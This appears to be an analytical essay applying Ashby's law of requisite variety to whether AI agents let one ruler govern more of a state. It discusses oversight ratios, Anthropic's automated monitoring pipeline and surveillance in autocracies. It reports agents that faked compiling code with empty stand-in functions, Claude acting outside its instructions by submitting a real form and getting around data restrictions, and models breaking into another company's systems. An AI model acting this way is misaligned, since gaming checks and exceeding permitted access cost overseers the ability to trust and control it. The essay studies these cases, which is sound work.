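Even a maker who knows what a machine should do may have to search an enormous number of candidates to find one that does it. Ashby gave the example of searching for one particular atom in the visible universe, which he put at about 10⁷³ atoms. Testing a million atoms a second would take so many centuries that he could not fit the number across a page. But if the searcher could ask every second which half of the remaining atoms contained the right one, the search would take just over four minutes, because 243 halvings are enough.

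Repeated halving works only if someone can say which half contains the target. It saves steps, but the answers still carry 243 bits, and whoever gives them must already have that information or be able to get it. When the target is the best design for a machine, there is often no way to tell which half of the possible designs contains it.

A person can build a regulator more capable than themselves if the problem splits into parts. Ashby took a machine with 50 inputs, each with 25 possible settings, or about 10⁷⁰ combinations. If each input affects only its own part of the machine, the maker can adjust one input at a time and needs at most 50 × 25 = 1,250 trials. If the effect of every setting depends on all the others, the maker has to try combinations.

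Ashby thought that the world is mostly divisible into parts that can be adjusted separately, and that people hardly notice this. He asked his readers to imagine a world where turning a page of his book might change the lights, move the table and alter the speed of the clock. Government is only partly divisible. A ruler can try out a new school timetable without affecting harbour dues, but bread prices, wages and soldiers' pay affect one another, so the right value for one depends on the other two.

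### Where the extra variety comes from

Ashby compared amplified regulation to a crane, whose driver only moves a lever while burning coal lifts the load. An engineer would say that nothing has been amplified, since the crane gives out no more energy than it takes in, but for someone unloading a ship, the crane does amplify the driver's strength. Ashby's simplest example of an amplifier was a boy whose father does the heavy lifting for him. Under the law of requisite variety, as under the conservation of energy, no more can come out than went in, but some of what goes in can come from a source other than the person being helped.

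Suppose there are 1,048,576 possible machines, so choosing one takes 20 bits. The ruler supplies 12 bits by answering twelve yes-or-no questions about what the machine should do, each of which rules out half of the remaining candidates. That leaves 256 machines, and the last 8 bits have to come from something else, which could be chance, the supplier or, for an AI model, its training data (the text and other material it learns from).

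How much this matters depends on how many of the 256 machines would suit the ruler. If all of them would, 12 bits were enough. If only 16 would, the ruler needed to supply 16 bits and is 4 short, so a random pick from the 256 would be suitable one time in 16. A supplier who knows and shares the ruler's aims will pick one of the 16, but a supplier with other aims can pick a machine that sends copies of the ruler's letters abroad and still passes all twelve tests.

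Training data are not a neutral substitute for chance. Ashby counted something as random only if it was unrelated to the system under study. Yesterday's price of a gold share could serve as a random number in an experiment on a rat in a maze, but not in a study of finance. Much of the text about a country fails this test because it comes from people who live there or have an interest in it. If officials have flattered the ruler in their reports for years, a model trained on those reports may learn to flatter the ruler too.

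With a real AI model, the ruler's share is likely to be far smaller than 12 bits in 20. A model with a billion adjustable numbers of 16 bits each would contain 16 billion bits. At Zheng and Meister's rate of 10 bits a second, a ruler working ten hours a day would need about 122 years to specify them. Fewer bits than that matter, because many different settings produce similar behavior, but training still determines almost all of them.

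In Ashby's view, nature had already produced regulators that exceed their original design. A mammal's genes don't specify how it should respond to every event in its life. They build a brain that can learn, and the environment supplies much of the rest, so the adult is a better regulator than the genes could have specified in detail. Ashby had made a similar argument in an earlier paper about chess. *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier* (Ashby, 1956) also argues that a machine that uses information from its own experience can become more selective than the person who built it.

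### A machine for choosing a society

That paper applied the idea to government. When a civilisation is getting out of hand, people look for a Napoleon, but intelligence tests had found nobody with an IQ above 200. Ashby thought this search was as misguided as the Romans breeding stronger slaves to solve their engineering problems, when they needed an engine.

Ashby argued that solving a problem means selecting the right answer, because producing possible answers is easy. If somebody read the collisions of air molecules as a code, every cubic centimetre of air would spell out a given short equation more than 100,000 times a second, along with every wrong version of it. A small selection can set off a larger one. In Ashby's example, he decides which of two plumbers to telephone, a selection of 1 bit, and his secretary then finds the number among 50,000 in the directory, a selection of 15.6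 bits.

Ashby proposed a way to seek a society with fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and an income of more than £500 a year for every family. The economy would be connected to a machine that could come to rest only when all three conditions held. Until then, the machine would keep changing the economy, using a random source for new arrangements. He had built a small device on this principle, the homeostat, which tried random settings of four connected boxes until four needles stayed in the middle. It had about 300,000 combinations to draw on, and he had not worked out in advance which ones would succeed.

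The search would take too long if the machine had to test every combination. With 1,000 components and 100 possible values for each, Ashby called the time needed "almost beyond thinking". If the machine could settle each component separately, it would need only 100,000 trials, which would take a little over a day at one a second. Ashby had some reason to think that economies divide into parts, at least for a while, but he admitted that nobody had explored this adequately.

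People would also have to live through every arrangement the machine rejected. If each trial lasted a month, 100,000 trials would take more than 8,000 years. Ashby's remedy was to search a model instead, as the astronomers Leverrier and Adams did when they found Neptune with pencil and paper. But an arrangement that works in a model may fail in the country if the model leaves out something important.

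The three conditions also don't cover the rest of society. The machine would come to rest if the government imprisoned the unemployed and stopped counting them, or if inflation raised every income above £500. It would have met its maker's specification, and the random source would have determined everything the maker left out.

### What must the maker still regulate?

A regulator can produce disturbances of its own. A ruler who sets up a security police to deal with plots has also created an organisation that is good at plotting. If the police have more possible responses than the ruler, the ruler can't counter everything they might do, for the same reason that the ruler couldn't deal with all the plots in person.

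The ruler might set up a second agency to watch the police. Ashby had no objection to extra levels, and remarked that a doctor who kept the air-conditioner mechanics healthy could claim to be regulating the rooms indirectly. Principia Cybernetica's *Control hierarchy* describes Aulin's law of requisite hierarchy, under which a system needs more levels of control the weaker each level is. But adding levels also makes the overall regulation worse, so a ruler can't keep making up for unreliable agencies by creating new ones.

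It's often much easier to judge a regulator by its results than to do its work. A ruler can learn from 1 bit a day whether the price of bread stayed within range, without knowing what 50,000 granary keepers did. But that check would miss a keeper who kept the price down by threatening the bakers. The ruler's remaining task is small only if the results that matter are few, visible and impossible to fake.

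In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues call what a system can do its intrinsic variety and what it will do its effective variety. An army that would refuse to fire on a crowd does not give the ruler that response, even if it has the weapons. A tax office may have the legal power to audit anybody but never audit the owners of large estates. A ruler who judges a regulator by an organisation chart or a list of a machine's features will overestimate how much it will regulate.

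A ruler may respond by tying the regulator down with rules, which usually reduces its effective variety. Suppose provincial offices face 4,096 kinds of trouble and can choose among 1,024 remedies. In the simple version of the law, without buffering, at least four outcomes remain possible. If the ruler fears disobedience and permits only 32 remedies, at least 128 remain possible. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* describes this as a trade-off between variety and alignment, which is how well a subordinate's goals serve those of the person or organisation above. A delivery company, for example, rarely wants to give its drivers unlimited discretion, although more discretion would help them deal with unexpected problems.

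The trade-off isn't universal. Sometimes a subordinate can't serve the superior's goals without more variety. A shepherd with a dog controls where the herd goes without controlling every sheep. Measures meant to secure control can also become disturbances, as when a manager restricts researchers so tightly that they no longer find good solutions.

The opposite mistake is also possible, because a subordinate who gains variety may acquire new goals. Chin and colleagues compare this to people who become rich and start to pursue things they could not have considered before. A security police force that used to follow suspects on foot and can now read everybody's messages might develop an interest in who succeeds the ruler.

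### Human variety times gain

Companies that use AI agents have a version of the ruler's problem, since their staff have to supervise systems that act much faster than people do. Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, argue that people can't do this without help, because the variety of the agents multiplies with their number, their tools and their freedom to act, while a person's capacity stays the same. They propose a condition that a company should meet before it puts agents to work:

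human variety × gain ≥ agent variety

The condition has to hold at the busiest moment, not just on average. The gain comes from things like summaries, software that sorts cases, rules about which cases go to a person, and AI assistants for the supervisors.

Suppose the agents can produce 4,096 kinds of case (12 bits), and a reviewer can tell apart and answer 16 kinds (4 bits). The gain from the software then has to be at least 256 (8 bits). Multiplying the counts is the same as adding the bits, so the reviewer supplies 4 of the 12 bits and the software supplies the other 8. The software makes distinctions that the reviewer never sees, so the reviewer's own variety does not grow. The law allows this, but it means that the software does most of the regulating, and somebody has to check the software's behaviour.

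The condition doesn't require the human to do anything. A reviewer who approves everything has only one response, so the human variety is 1, or 0 bits, and a gain of 4,096 satisfies the inequality on its own. Telukunta and colleagues want the inequality to separate real oversight from ceremonial oversight, but it can't do that by itself.

They also give a version in terms of entropy, with A for the agents' behaviour and O for the overseers' responses:

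H(O) ≥ H(A) − H(A given O)

The right-hand side is the amount that somebody could learn about the agents from the overseers' responses. This can never exceed the entropy of the responses, so the inequality is true of every possible overseer. For the reviewer who approves everything, both sides are zero. The inequality becomes informative only when rearranged to give H(A given O) ≥ H(A) − H(O). If the agents' behaviour has 12 bits of entropy and the overseers' responses have 4, at least 8 bits of the behaviour cannot be recovered from the responses. The framework does ask companies to measure how well people handle approvals and practise overriding the agents, and those tests could catch the reviewer who approves everything.

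Part of the gain also comes from summaries, which are attenuators in Beer's sense. They reduce the variety that reaches the reviewer but give the reviewer no new responses. If a summary puts a routine refund and a fraud under the same heading, supervision gets worse even though the numbers in the inequality look better.

A company that can easily add agents can quickly outgrow a fixed gain in regulatory capacity. If every agent has four distinguishable behaviours, independent of the other agents' behaviours, each extra agent multiplies the number of combinations by four. Agents can also affect one another, and the number of possible pairs rises from 45 among ten agents to 4,950 among a hundred. These figures overstate the difficulty when most of the behaviour is harmless, since a hundred agents that write harmless letters in different ways need no response.

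Interactions between agents are harder to dismiss. Telukunta and colleagues describe a scenario in which one agent mistakes a harmless login for a break-in and records it in a shared store of information. Other agents rely on the record to lock people's accounts and cut off their devices, and staff receive thousands of reports that each look plausible. The scenario combines kinds of failure that other sources had recorded separately, so it isn't evidence of how often this happens, but it shows how regulators can together create a disturbance even when each responds correctly to the information it receives.

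### Can a group be more complex than the person who controls it?

In *Complexity rising* (2002), the physicist Yaneer Bar-Yam argued that a group whose collective behaviour one person controls cannot behave in a more complex way than that person. This seems to contradict Ashby's conclusion.

He measures complexity by the number of independent behaviours, and distinguishes between scales according to how many parts act together in each. Suppose 1,000 soldiers can each step left or right:

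| How the soldiers move | Independent choices | Soldiers acting together in each |
|---|---|---|
| Everybody chooses separately | 1,000 | 1 |
| Ten companies each move as a body | 10 | 100 |
| The whole army moves as a body | 1 | 1,000 |

Soldiers who each choose their own movements show the most variety, but those movements largely cancel out at the scale of the whole army. An army that moves as one body can break an enemy line, but it has only two possible movements. Ten companies that each move as a unit have 1,024 possible combinations of movements, each with more force than a single soldier could provide.

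Bar-Yam considers an idealised hierarchy in which people can coordinate only through their superiors. To work with a colleague in another department, someone has to ask their boss, and the request goes up until it reaches a boss they share. Any coordination between major parts of the organisation therefore has to pass through the person at the top. That person can take in and pass on only so much information, which limits how complex the coordinated behaviour can be. Bar-Yam concludes that a hierarchy amplifies the scale of one person's behaviour but not its complexity. For example, an emperor can get 100,000 men to march, but they all do the simple thing he ordered.

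The limit doesn't apply to people who can coordinate directly, as they do in any real organisation. Bar-Yam thought the demands on societies had recently outgrown what one person could coordinate, and that this helped to explain the fall of dictatorships in Latin America, the break-up of the Soviet bloc and the growing use of teams in companies. These events fit his argument but are a poor test of it, because debt, lost wars and nationalism can also bring down a dictatorship, and we can't use the argument to work out which dictatorships should have survived.

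Later work turned the idea into a version of Ashby's law. Bar-Yam's *Multiscale variety in complex systems* (2004) added the requirement that the parts of a system act together on a large enough scale. A thousand separate village constables could not do this against an invasion. *A Formal Definition of Scale-dependent Complexity and the Multi-scale Law* (2022) develops the mathematics. According to *An Information-Theoretic Formalism for Multiscale Structure in Complex Systems*, a large structure may not need to respond to small changes, just as a surface doesn't respond to each raindrop. A coarse description may also be enough for dealing with large changes.

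That helps a single ruler with some tasks. The ruler may need only a few responses to an invasion, and can order them without knowing what is happening in every village. The constables can deal with the quarrels. The hardest tasks for one person are large ones in which many different actions have to fit together.

Bar-Yam's *Complexity Rising* gives the example of feeding a city, which involves thousands of supermarkets and tens of thousands of restaurants with different needs, many suppliers, and foods that need different kinds of storage and transport. Buyers and sellers manage this between them. He thought a central controller could hope to manage it only by offering a few products in a few shops, and would often fail even then. He also doubted that a computer program could allocate a country's oil, partly because getting all the data in and out would be difficult. That difficulty is a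 practical limit on data and computation, whereas his argument about hierarchies concerns the capacity of whoever is at the top.

Ashby is right about the granaries because each keeper can respond to the local price without consulting anyone else. The ruler sets one rule for all of them, and the variety in their responses comes from the villages. But if the harvest fails and the keepers have to share grain and wagons, opening one granary affects what the others can do. They may still manage if they can bargain with one another. If every arrangement has to go through the ruler, Bar-Yam's limit applies, and a better rule for opening the granaries won't remove it.

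The load from such arrangements grows quickly. If each pair among 300 factories needs one yes-or-no decision a day, the ruler must make 44,850 decisions, which would take about 75 minutes at 10 bits a second. With 3,000 factories there are about 4.5 million decisions a day, which would take 125 hours. A machine could make them instead, if it got the necessary data, and the economy would then behave in more complex ways than the ruler could. Bar-Yam's argument would still hold, but with the machine as the controller. The ruler could choose the machine's aims, check some of its results and switch it off, but approving every decision would again take 125 hours a day.

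## Does AI let one person act on more of a state at once?

There is no known case of a ruler who governs a state mainly through AI. The best evidence on whether one person can direct many machines comes from software companies, where some engineers now run dozens of AI agents at a time. An AI agent is a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Software suits agents unusually well, so a ruler would probably get less from them than these companies do.

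### More output or more variety?

AI's contribution, like that of Beer's shop assistants, depends on how many different, fitting responses it adds. Suppose a ruler receives 50,000 petitions a day, of eight equally common kinds that each need a different answer. A machine that sends everybody the same letter gives a suitable answer to about 6,250 people. Choosing the right answer from eight takes 3 bits, so a machine that always recognises the kind of petition makes 150,000 bits of fitting choices a day. At Zheng and Meister's 10 bits a second, the ruler would need more than four hours to make the same choices.

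Real machines fall in between. If the machine picks the wrong letter one time in ten, and its mistakes are spread evenly over the other seven letters, each letter carries only about 2.25 bits of fitting choice. The machine also sends 5,000 people a day the wrong answer, and many of them will write again.

Figures about AI often measure how much it produces, not whether the output meets a need. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, accounts for 4.5% of all public commits (saved changes) on the code-sharing site GitHub, or 2.6 million a week. Those figures don't measure how many of the changes anybody needed. In 2025 Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce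 "lots of very low value code".

### One engineer and 64 agents

The clearest case of one person directing many AI agents is a rewrite of Bun, a toolkit for running JavaScript programs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner moved it from the programming language Zig to Rust. The old version had 535,496 lines of code, not counting comments. Sumner ran about 50 automated workflows over 11 days in May 2026, with up to 64 copies of Anthropic's model Claude working at once. The work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's usual prices. He thinks three engineers who already knew the code would have needed about a year.

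The process went roughly like this:

1. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate common patterns, and Claude wrote the results up as a guide for the other agents.
2. He tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448.
3. For each file, one agent wrote the translation, two others looked for mistakes, and a fourth made the corrections. The two reviewers saw only the new code, without the writer's reasoning, and had instructions to assume it was wrong.
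4. The compiler, which turns code into something a computer can run, then reported about 16,000 errors. The agents divided these up and repaired them.
5. The agents ran Bun's existing tests, which contain over a million checks, and fixed failures until every test passed on all six types of computer.

At three minutes each, the 16,000 errors alone would have taken one person 800 hours. The errors needed many different repairs, and the compiler and tests showed whether each one worked. So the agents gave Sumner many different responses that fit the errors and that he could not have made himself.

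He still spent most of the 11 days reading the agents' output and changing their instructions when something went wrong. Early on, agents sharing one copy of the code kept undoing each other's unfinished work, so he banned the commands that caused this and divided the agents among four copies. Later, when he asked them to get the code to compile, some got rid of the errors by replacing the faulty functions with empty stand-ins. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within a few hours. Each rule was short but applied to dozens of agents, as a single bread price could apply to 50,000 granaries.

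Most of the variety came from sources other than Sumner. At 10 bits a second, he could have made about 4 million bits of choices in eleven ten-hour days. The agents wrote 690 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Even at 1 bit per token, that would be over 170 times as much. But the old code had already settled almost everything the new code had to do, and Bun's team had spent years writing the tests. Sumner thought there were only two big questions, whether to rewrite everything at once and how closely to follow the original. He chose to follow it very closely.

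Sumner couldn't have read all the results either. The agents added about a million lines. If a line takes as long to read as five words, reading them all at 200 words a minute would take about 42 ten-hour days. He read a lot of the code side by side with the original, and otherwise checked that the reviewing agents were catching mistakes.

The rewrite is known to have broken 19 things that used to work, and his team has since fixed them. The rewrite also fixed 128 older bugs. Most of the new bugs came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently, and the million checks had missed them. Claude Code has used the new version since June, and according to Sumner barely anyone noticed.

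Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so his estimate of a year's work by hand is an interested party's guess, although anybody can inspect the code. He used a version of the model that was not yet on sale. Anthropic also reports, in a guide to such projects, that individual developers moved ten code packages, each tens or hundreds of thousands of lines long, to new languages in a month.

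### A company with 30,000 agents

Anthropic as a whole runs far more agents than Sumner did. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were working on the company's most-used internal platform at any one time in August 2026. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published that September, covers how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee the agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

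People check very little of this work directly. Software examines each action before an agent carries it out, and other software goes through the records afterwards:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Decisions that the first check analysed in August | More than 1 billion |
| Decisions that it blocked | About 1 in 47,000, or over 21,000 |
| Records that the second check flagged for more automated review | About 100,000 a week |
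| Cases that reached a person | About 50 a week |

Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that one or two in every thousand records are flagged, so there must be 50 to 100 million records a week. People see about one in every one or two million of them.

This resembles Beer's chain from the factories to the minister, with software in place of most of the managers. It allows a small number of people to be responsible for a huge number of actions, as long as the software detects what matters. We can't tell from the number of blocked decisions whether it does, because the table would look the same even if the software missed half of all harmful actions.

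Anthropic also says that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. On a scale by the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy, "leads" is the second-highest level, where the AI can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did not reach full autonomy in any area that Anthropic measured. The company based the figure on internal records, including messages between staff, and acknowledged the risk of using AI to judge work that AI has done.

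An agent that "leads" a task makes most of the choices in it, so a ruler would gain only if those choices were acceptable. A whole company runs the 30,000 agents, with many engineers giving them work, so Sumner's 64 is a better indication of how many agents one person can direct closely.

### How much faster does the work get done?

The measured effect of 30,000 agents on a company's results is large, but much smaller than their effect on its output. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed its staff. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports METR's estimate that the company is improving its models' ability to do "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR thought that much of the acceleration came from AI. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards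 Potential RSI in 2027* gives the range of uncertainty as about 1.3 to 3 times.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a reply in which Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said the company did this partly to avoid helping other developers go faster. He also wrote that METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own.

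Results can grow much more slowly than labour. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that AI progress as a whole would double only if researchers worked about five times as fast, because progress also depends on things like computing power. The relationship would be different for a state, but its results would also depend on more than labour. Even if AI wrote a ministry's farming plans a hundred times faster, the wheat would still take a season to grow.

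Average gains for ordinary workers are smaller still. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) collects studies that found gains of 14–15% in customer support, 26% in software development and 50% in marketing output. Most of these studies probably tested older tools, and people who used AI as an assistant rather than directing a group of agents. They may therefore reveal little about what someone like Sumner can do, but they are a better guide to what happens when a government gives AI to its whole staff.

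The work that people still do themselves also limits the gain. The Decoder reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, although the company can imagine 100 people doing the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Suppose a ruler's decisions used to take an hour each, including ten minutes for the ruler to read the file and decide. If AI did the other fifty minutes' work instantly, the ruler could make six times as many decisions. Making a hundred times as many would leave 36 seconds for each. Sumner avoided the review bottleneck by having agents review the code, which was reasonable because the tests could catch mistakes that both the writer and the reviewers had missed.

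### New disturbances from the agents

Agents can also do things nobody asked them to do. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude acted outside its instructions, such as by submitting a sensitive form on a real website or getting around restrictions on data. Some of the websites belonged to American federal, state or local agencies, and Anthropic notified the agencies and the White House. Anthropic says these cases had very little effect in the real world and were much less serious than the security incidents it had reported in July and September.

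OpenAI had a more serious incident in 2026. It paused some of its training after finding that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

In these cases the agents were meant to do ordinary work or take tests, and the companies had a strong interest in preventing such behaviour. A ruler's agents would have access to tax records, police files and payment systems, where an unwanted action could do far more harm than on a public website. They could weaken the ruler without seizing power. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* defines control as the ability to set achievable goals and reliably reach them, and argues that people can lose it because AI disrupts things, even if no AI gains control.

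The number of cases would grow with the number of agents. Anthropic's 30,000 agents made over a billion decisions in a month, or roughly 1,100 each per day. If a ruler ran a million agents and the same share of their decisions needed blocking, software would have to block almost 23,000 a day. Many of the blocked decisions would be harmless, but somebody would have to decide which kinds of decisions the software should block.

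Copies of one model can also fail together, which Telukunta and colleagues call a monoculture risk. Suppose 20,000 widows apply for a pension. If independent clerks each misread the rule once in a thousand cases, about 20 widows are wrongly refused, and they can complain to an office that is working normally. If every agent is a copy of a model that has misunderstood the rule, all 20,000 are refused in the same week. The ruler then faces a nationwide disturbance that the same agents can't correct, because they would give the same answer again.

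Groups of agents may also behave in ways that nobody would predict from testing them one at a time. Telukunta and colleagues cite experiments in which groups of 24 to 200 agents developed shared conventions, and biases that none of them had individually. Of the publicly recorded failures of agents in use, they classified 82% as spreading between levels, such as from one agent to a group and then to the people in charge. They also scored 35 public deployments of agents on their own five-level scale, and all 35 fell in the lowest band. These scores are weaker evidence than the 82% figure, because the scale is new and they have a framework to promote.

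They suggest adjusting how much freedom an agent has. A company sets a budget for bad decisions and lets its agents do less on their own as they use it up. A tax office could let agents approve refunds until its auditors find 100 wrong ones in a month, and then send all refunds to its staff. The ruler would only have to choose that limit. But if the agents approve 20,000 refunds a day and a clerk can check 100, the office would need 200 clerks in reserve who still know how to do the job.

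### Which state work is like rewriting code?

Sumner's agents had an existing program to copy and a cheap way to find out whether each piece worked. They could make mistakes in private, because he didn't release anything until the tests passed. Stanford HAI likewise finds that AI raises productivity most in structured, measurable work whose results are easy to monitor. Some of a state's work is like this and some isn't:

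| Work | What would reveal a mistake | Could the state undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Moving pension records to a new computer system | The old and new systems would pay out different amounts | Yes, if it runs both for a while before switching |
| Sending out tax bills | People with bills that are too high would complain, but people with bills that are too low wouldn't | Usually, with a refund or a second bill |
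| Setting the price of bread | Queues or unsold loaves, after some days | Partly |
| Settling a strike | The strikers might walk out again months later | Rarely, since nobody can go back and try another offer |
| Arresting organisers before a protest | Perhaps nothing, because a protest that never happens looks the same whether or not the police were right | Not fully |

For the work in the first two rows, a government could build something like Bun's tests from its own records. It could give the agents 10,000 old pension claims and compare their answers with the clerks' decisions. This would find many mistakes, but it would also teach the agents to repeat the clerks' mistakes and prejudices. The same thing happened on a small scale with Bun, where the agents copied an error from the old code. The old code could never reach that error, but another mistake in the rewrite exposed it.

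Tests on old cases would also miss errors in situations those cases don't cover. A word such as "income" may mean one thing in a tax law and another in a benefits law, much as some code looked the same in Zig and Rust but did different things. Agents that had learned from one office could use that office's meaning in the other and give wrong answers that look normal.

Public decisions also differ from software because people often disagree about the right answer. Everybody who worked on Bun wanted it to behave as before. When a government decides who gets a flat or who may stay in the country, an agent can follow the written rules and still reach a result that much of the public thinks is wrong. The EU's AI Act will require human overseers who can understand, interrupt and override high-risk AI systems. A ruler who sets the law alone could drop such a requirement, and would then hear about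 bad decisions mainly from people who dared to complain.

So AI could plausibly let one person handle much more of a state's routine work, such as records, payments, permits and paperwork inspections. This would help a ruler who wants a working economy, though prices and wages are harder to test separately than Bun's files were.

AI agents would help a ruler less with detecting coup plots than with other tasks, though detecting plots matters most to a ruler who mainly wants to stay in office. Agents could read every message that fifty commanders send, but they would have few past coups to learn from. The ruler could find out that the agents had missed a plot only when it happened. If they accused an innocent commander, the arrest might turn some of the others against the ruler.

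## Does AI narrow what reaches the ruler?

AI agents can carry out a ruler's orders, but the ruler first has to know what to order. A country of 50 million people can produce more news in a day than one person can take in, so the ruler has to rely on a clerk, an AI system that writes summaries, or one of Stafford Beer's attenuators, such as a national average, to condense it. Each of these drops some differences between situations, and the ruler's control depends on which differences are dropped and who decides what to drop.

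### What can a summary safely leave out?

In one case that Ashby worked out in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, merging two things loses nothing. A system moves between four states, a, b, c and d, with fixed probabilities. The letters could stand for a province's weekly reports on strikes, if every strike lasts at least two weeks:

| Report | Meaning | Next week's report |
|---|---|---|
| a | Last week of a strike | b (60%) or c (40%) |
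| b | No strike | b (60%) or c (40%) |
| c | First week of a strike | a (30%) or d (70%) |
| d | Middle week of a strike | a (30%) or d (70%) |

Suppose a clerk writes X for both a and d, so that the reports b, c, d, d, a, b become b, c, X, X, X, b. The ruler can still work out the original reports. Because d is a middle week, the next report is always a or d, which the clerk writes as X. Because a is a last week, the next report is always b or c. So an X before another X was a d, and an X before b or c was an a. Ashby calculated that both versions carry about 0.92 bits a letter.

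Attenuation is lossless if the receiver can work out the original from what arrives, and lossy if not. This clerk's version is lossless but slow, because the ruler can't tell that a strike has ended until the next report. The delay would matter if the ruler wanted trains ready for the day the mines reopened.

Most summaries lose detail, which does no harm as long as the troubles they merge need the same response. In the earlier plan for eight troubles, crop failures and bank runs both call for money, so a report can put them together under "economic trouble" without affecting the ruler's response. But epidemics call for money and floods for troops, so a ruler who reads only "natural disaster" can't tell which to send. If the two are equally common, sending troops to every disaster will be wrong half the time, however accurately the report counts disasters.

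A clerk who knew the plan could shorten each report to one word, "money" or "troops". That takes 1 bit instead of 3, and the outcomes would be just as good. But the clerk would then be choosing the response, and the ruler couldn't tell from the reports whether the clerk chose well. The right categories also change with the plan. If the ruler buys a vaccine, somebody has to notice that epidemics now need their own category.

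### Why do people hide things from rulers?

Clerks and machines can pass on only what people reveal. Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, writes that authoritarian governments want both to stop their opponents from organising and to know what citizens really think. Censorship helps with the first but makes people less willing to say what they think. This is one form of what political scientists call the dictator's dilemma, in which the more a ruler punishes criticism, the harder it is to find out how much hostility there is. Farrell thinks this dilemma explains why such governments run opinion polls that only officials may read.

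Suppose 30% of a country opposes the ruler, and officials ask everybody for their view. If people answer honestly, each answer carries about 0.88 bits of information about the person's real view. If only one opponent in ten dares to admit their opposition, 3% of the answers are hostile, and each answer carries about 0.05 bits, a sixteenth as much.

The total is no more helpful. If 3% of answers are hostile, the ruler can't tell whether only 3% of people are opponents and all of them admit it, or whether there are more opponents and some hide it. Asking 50 million people instead of 50,000 would make the percentage more exact but wouldn't settle this, and neither would having a machine read every answer.

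Officials also have reasons to hide things. *Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) gives the example of the first Covid outbreak. China had built an online system for reporting diseases after the SARS epidemic of 2003, but when a similar disease appeared in Wuhan in late 2019, the local authorities didn't use it. They punished a doctor who had warned of the disease, and kept reporting no new cases until some important local political meetings were over. The faster channel made no difference because the people who controlled it preferred to keep quiet.

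### Can cameras get round the officials?

AI might ease the dilemma by tracking what people do instead of relying on what officials write about them. Weber (2025), in *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State*, argues that this is one of its attractions for China's leaders. The country has about 700 million surveillance cameras, and it is combining data so that officials can monitor whole regions on one screen. Two such regions already cover more than a fifth of the population. Local officials hoping for promotion will find it harder to play down a riot or exaggerate a success when cameras record what happened. Reports from Tibet still have to pass through layers of bureaucrats, but Weber expects that to change.

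David Yang (2024), in *China: Autocracy 2.0*, also thinks an autocracy can partly escape the dilemma. He argues that autocracies that rely on coercion end up short of information, but that China has used economic incentives, bureaucracy and technology to govern with much more of it. He thinks China might return to the older kind of rule as growth slows.

The data still can't reach the ruler unfiltered, though. A ruler who looked at a different camera every ten seconds for ten hours a day would need over 530 years to see all 700 million once. Software has to choose which pictures to show, so it replaces the bureaucrats as the attenuator, but the people who set it up still have careers to protect. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) describes leaked documents about surveillance technology that China exports, in which software flags suspicious users and human analysts then adjust its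 sensitivity. An analyst whose superiors dislike alarms could easily turn the sensitivity down.

Cameras also record what people do in public, which may not show what they will do next. In 2024 tens of thousands of students in Henan province took up cycling 65 kilometres at night from Zhengzhou to Kaifeng. They carried the national flag and bought breakfast. Weber writes that the authorities watched the rides for weeks with drones, cameras and AI, and were still shocked. The cameras had worked, but it was hard to decide what a large, cheerful and patriotic crowd meant.

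Protesters against Covid lockdowns in November 2022 posed a similar problem by holding up blank sheets of paper. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* points out that this expressed dissent without any forbidden words for the authorities to act on. It also describes a cycle called "threshold whiplash", in which officials apply controls too broadly at sensitive moments and face a backlash, and Beijing then abruptly loosens the controls.

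### What can AI learn from a censored country?

AI could make the dilemma worse, because it learns from what people have already dared to write. *Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell et al.) argues that autocracies that rely on machine learning may come to see a false consensus, mainly because errors can reinforce themselves. Suppose two districts have equal numbers of dissidents, but the police made 60 arrests in one last year and 40 in the other. If software divides this year's patrols in the same proportion, and arrests are proportional to patrols, the police will make 60 and 40 arrests again. Every year the figures will make it look as if the first district has 50% more dissidents than the second.

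This happens in democracies too, but the article argues that people there who suffer from the error can complain in public and have some chance of getting it corrected. In an autocracy, the people at the top may remain unaware of it. Farrell himself later called the article's arguments plausible, but not something to stake one's life on.

Eddie Yang, a political scientist at Purdue University, tested part of the argument. According to Farrell, Yang scored 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network similar to Twitter, for political sensitivity, using a model that a Chinese social media company uses. *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* reports that AI censors less accurately the more repression there has been, especially during political crises. In an earlier draft, quoted in *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), Yang called this the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma".

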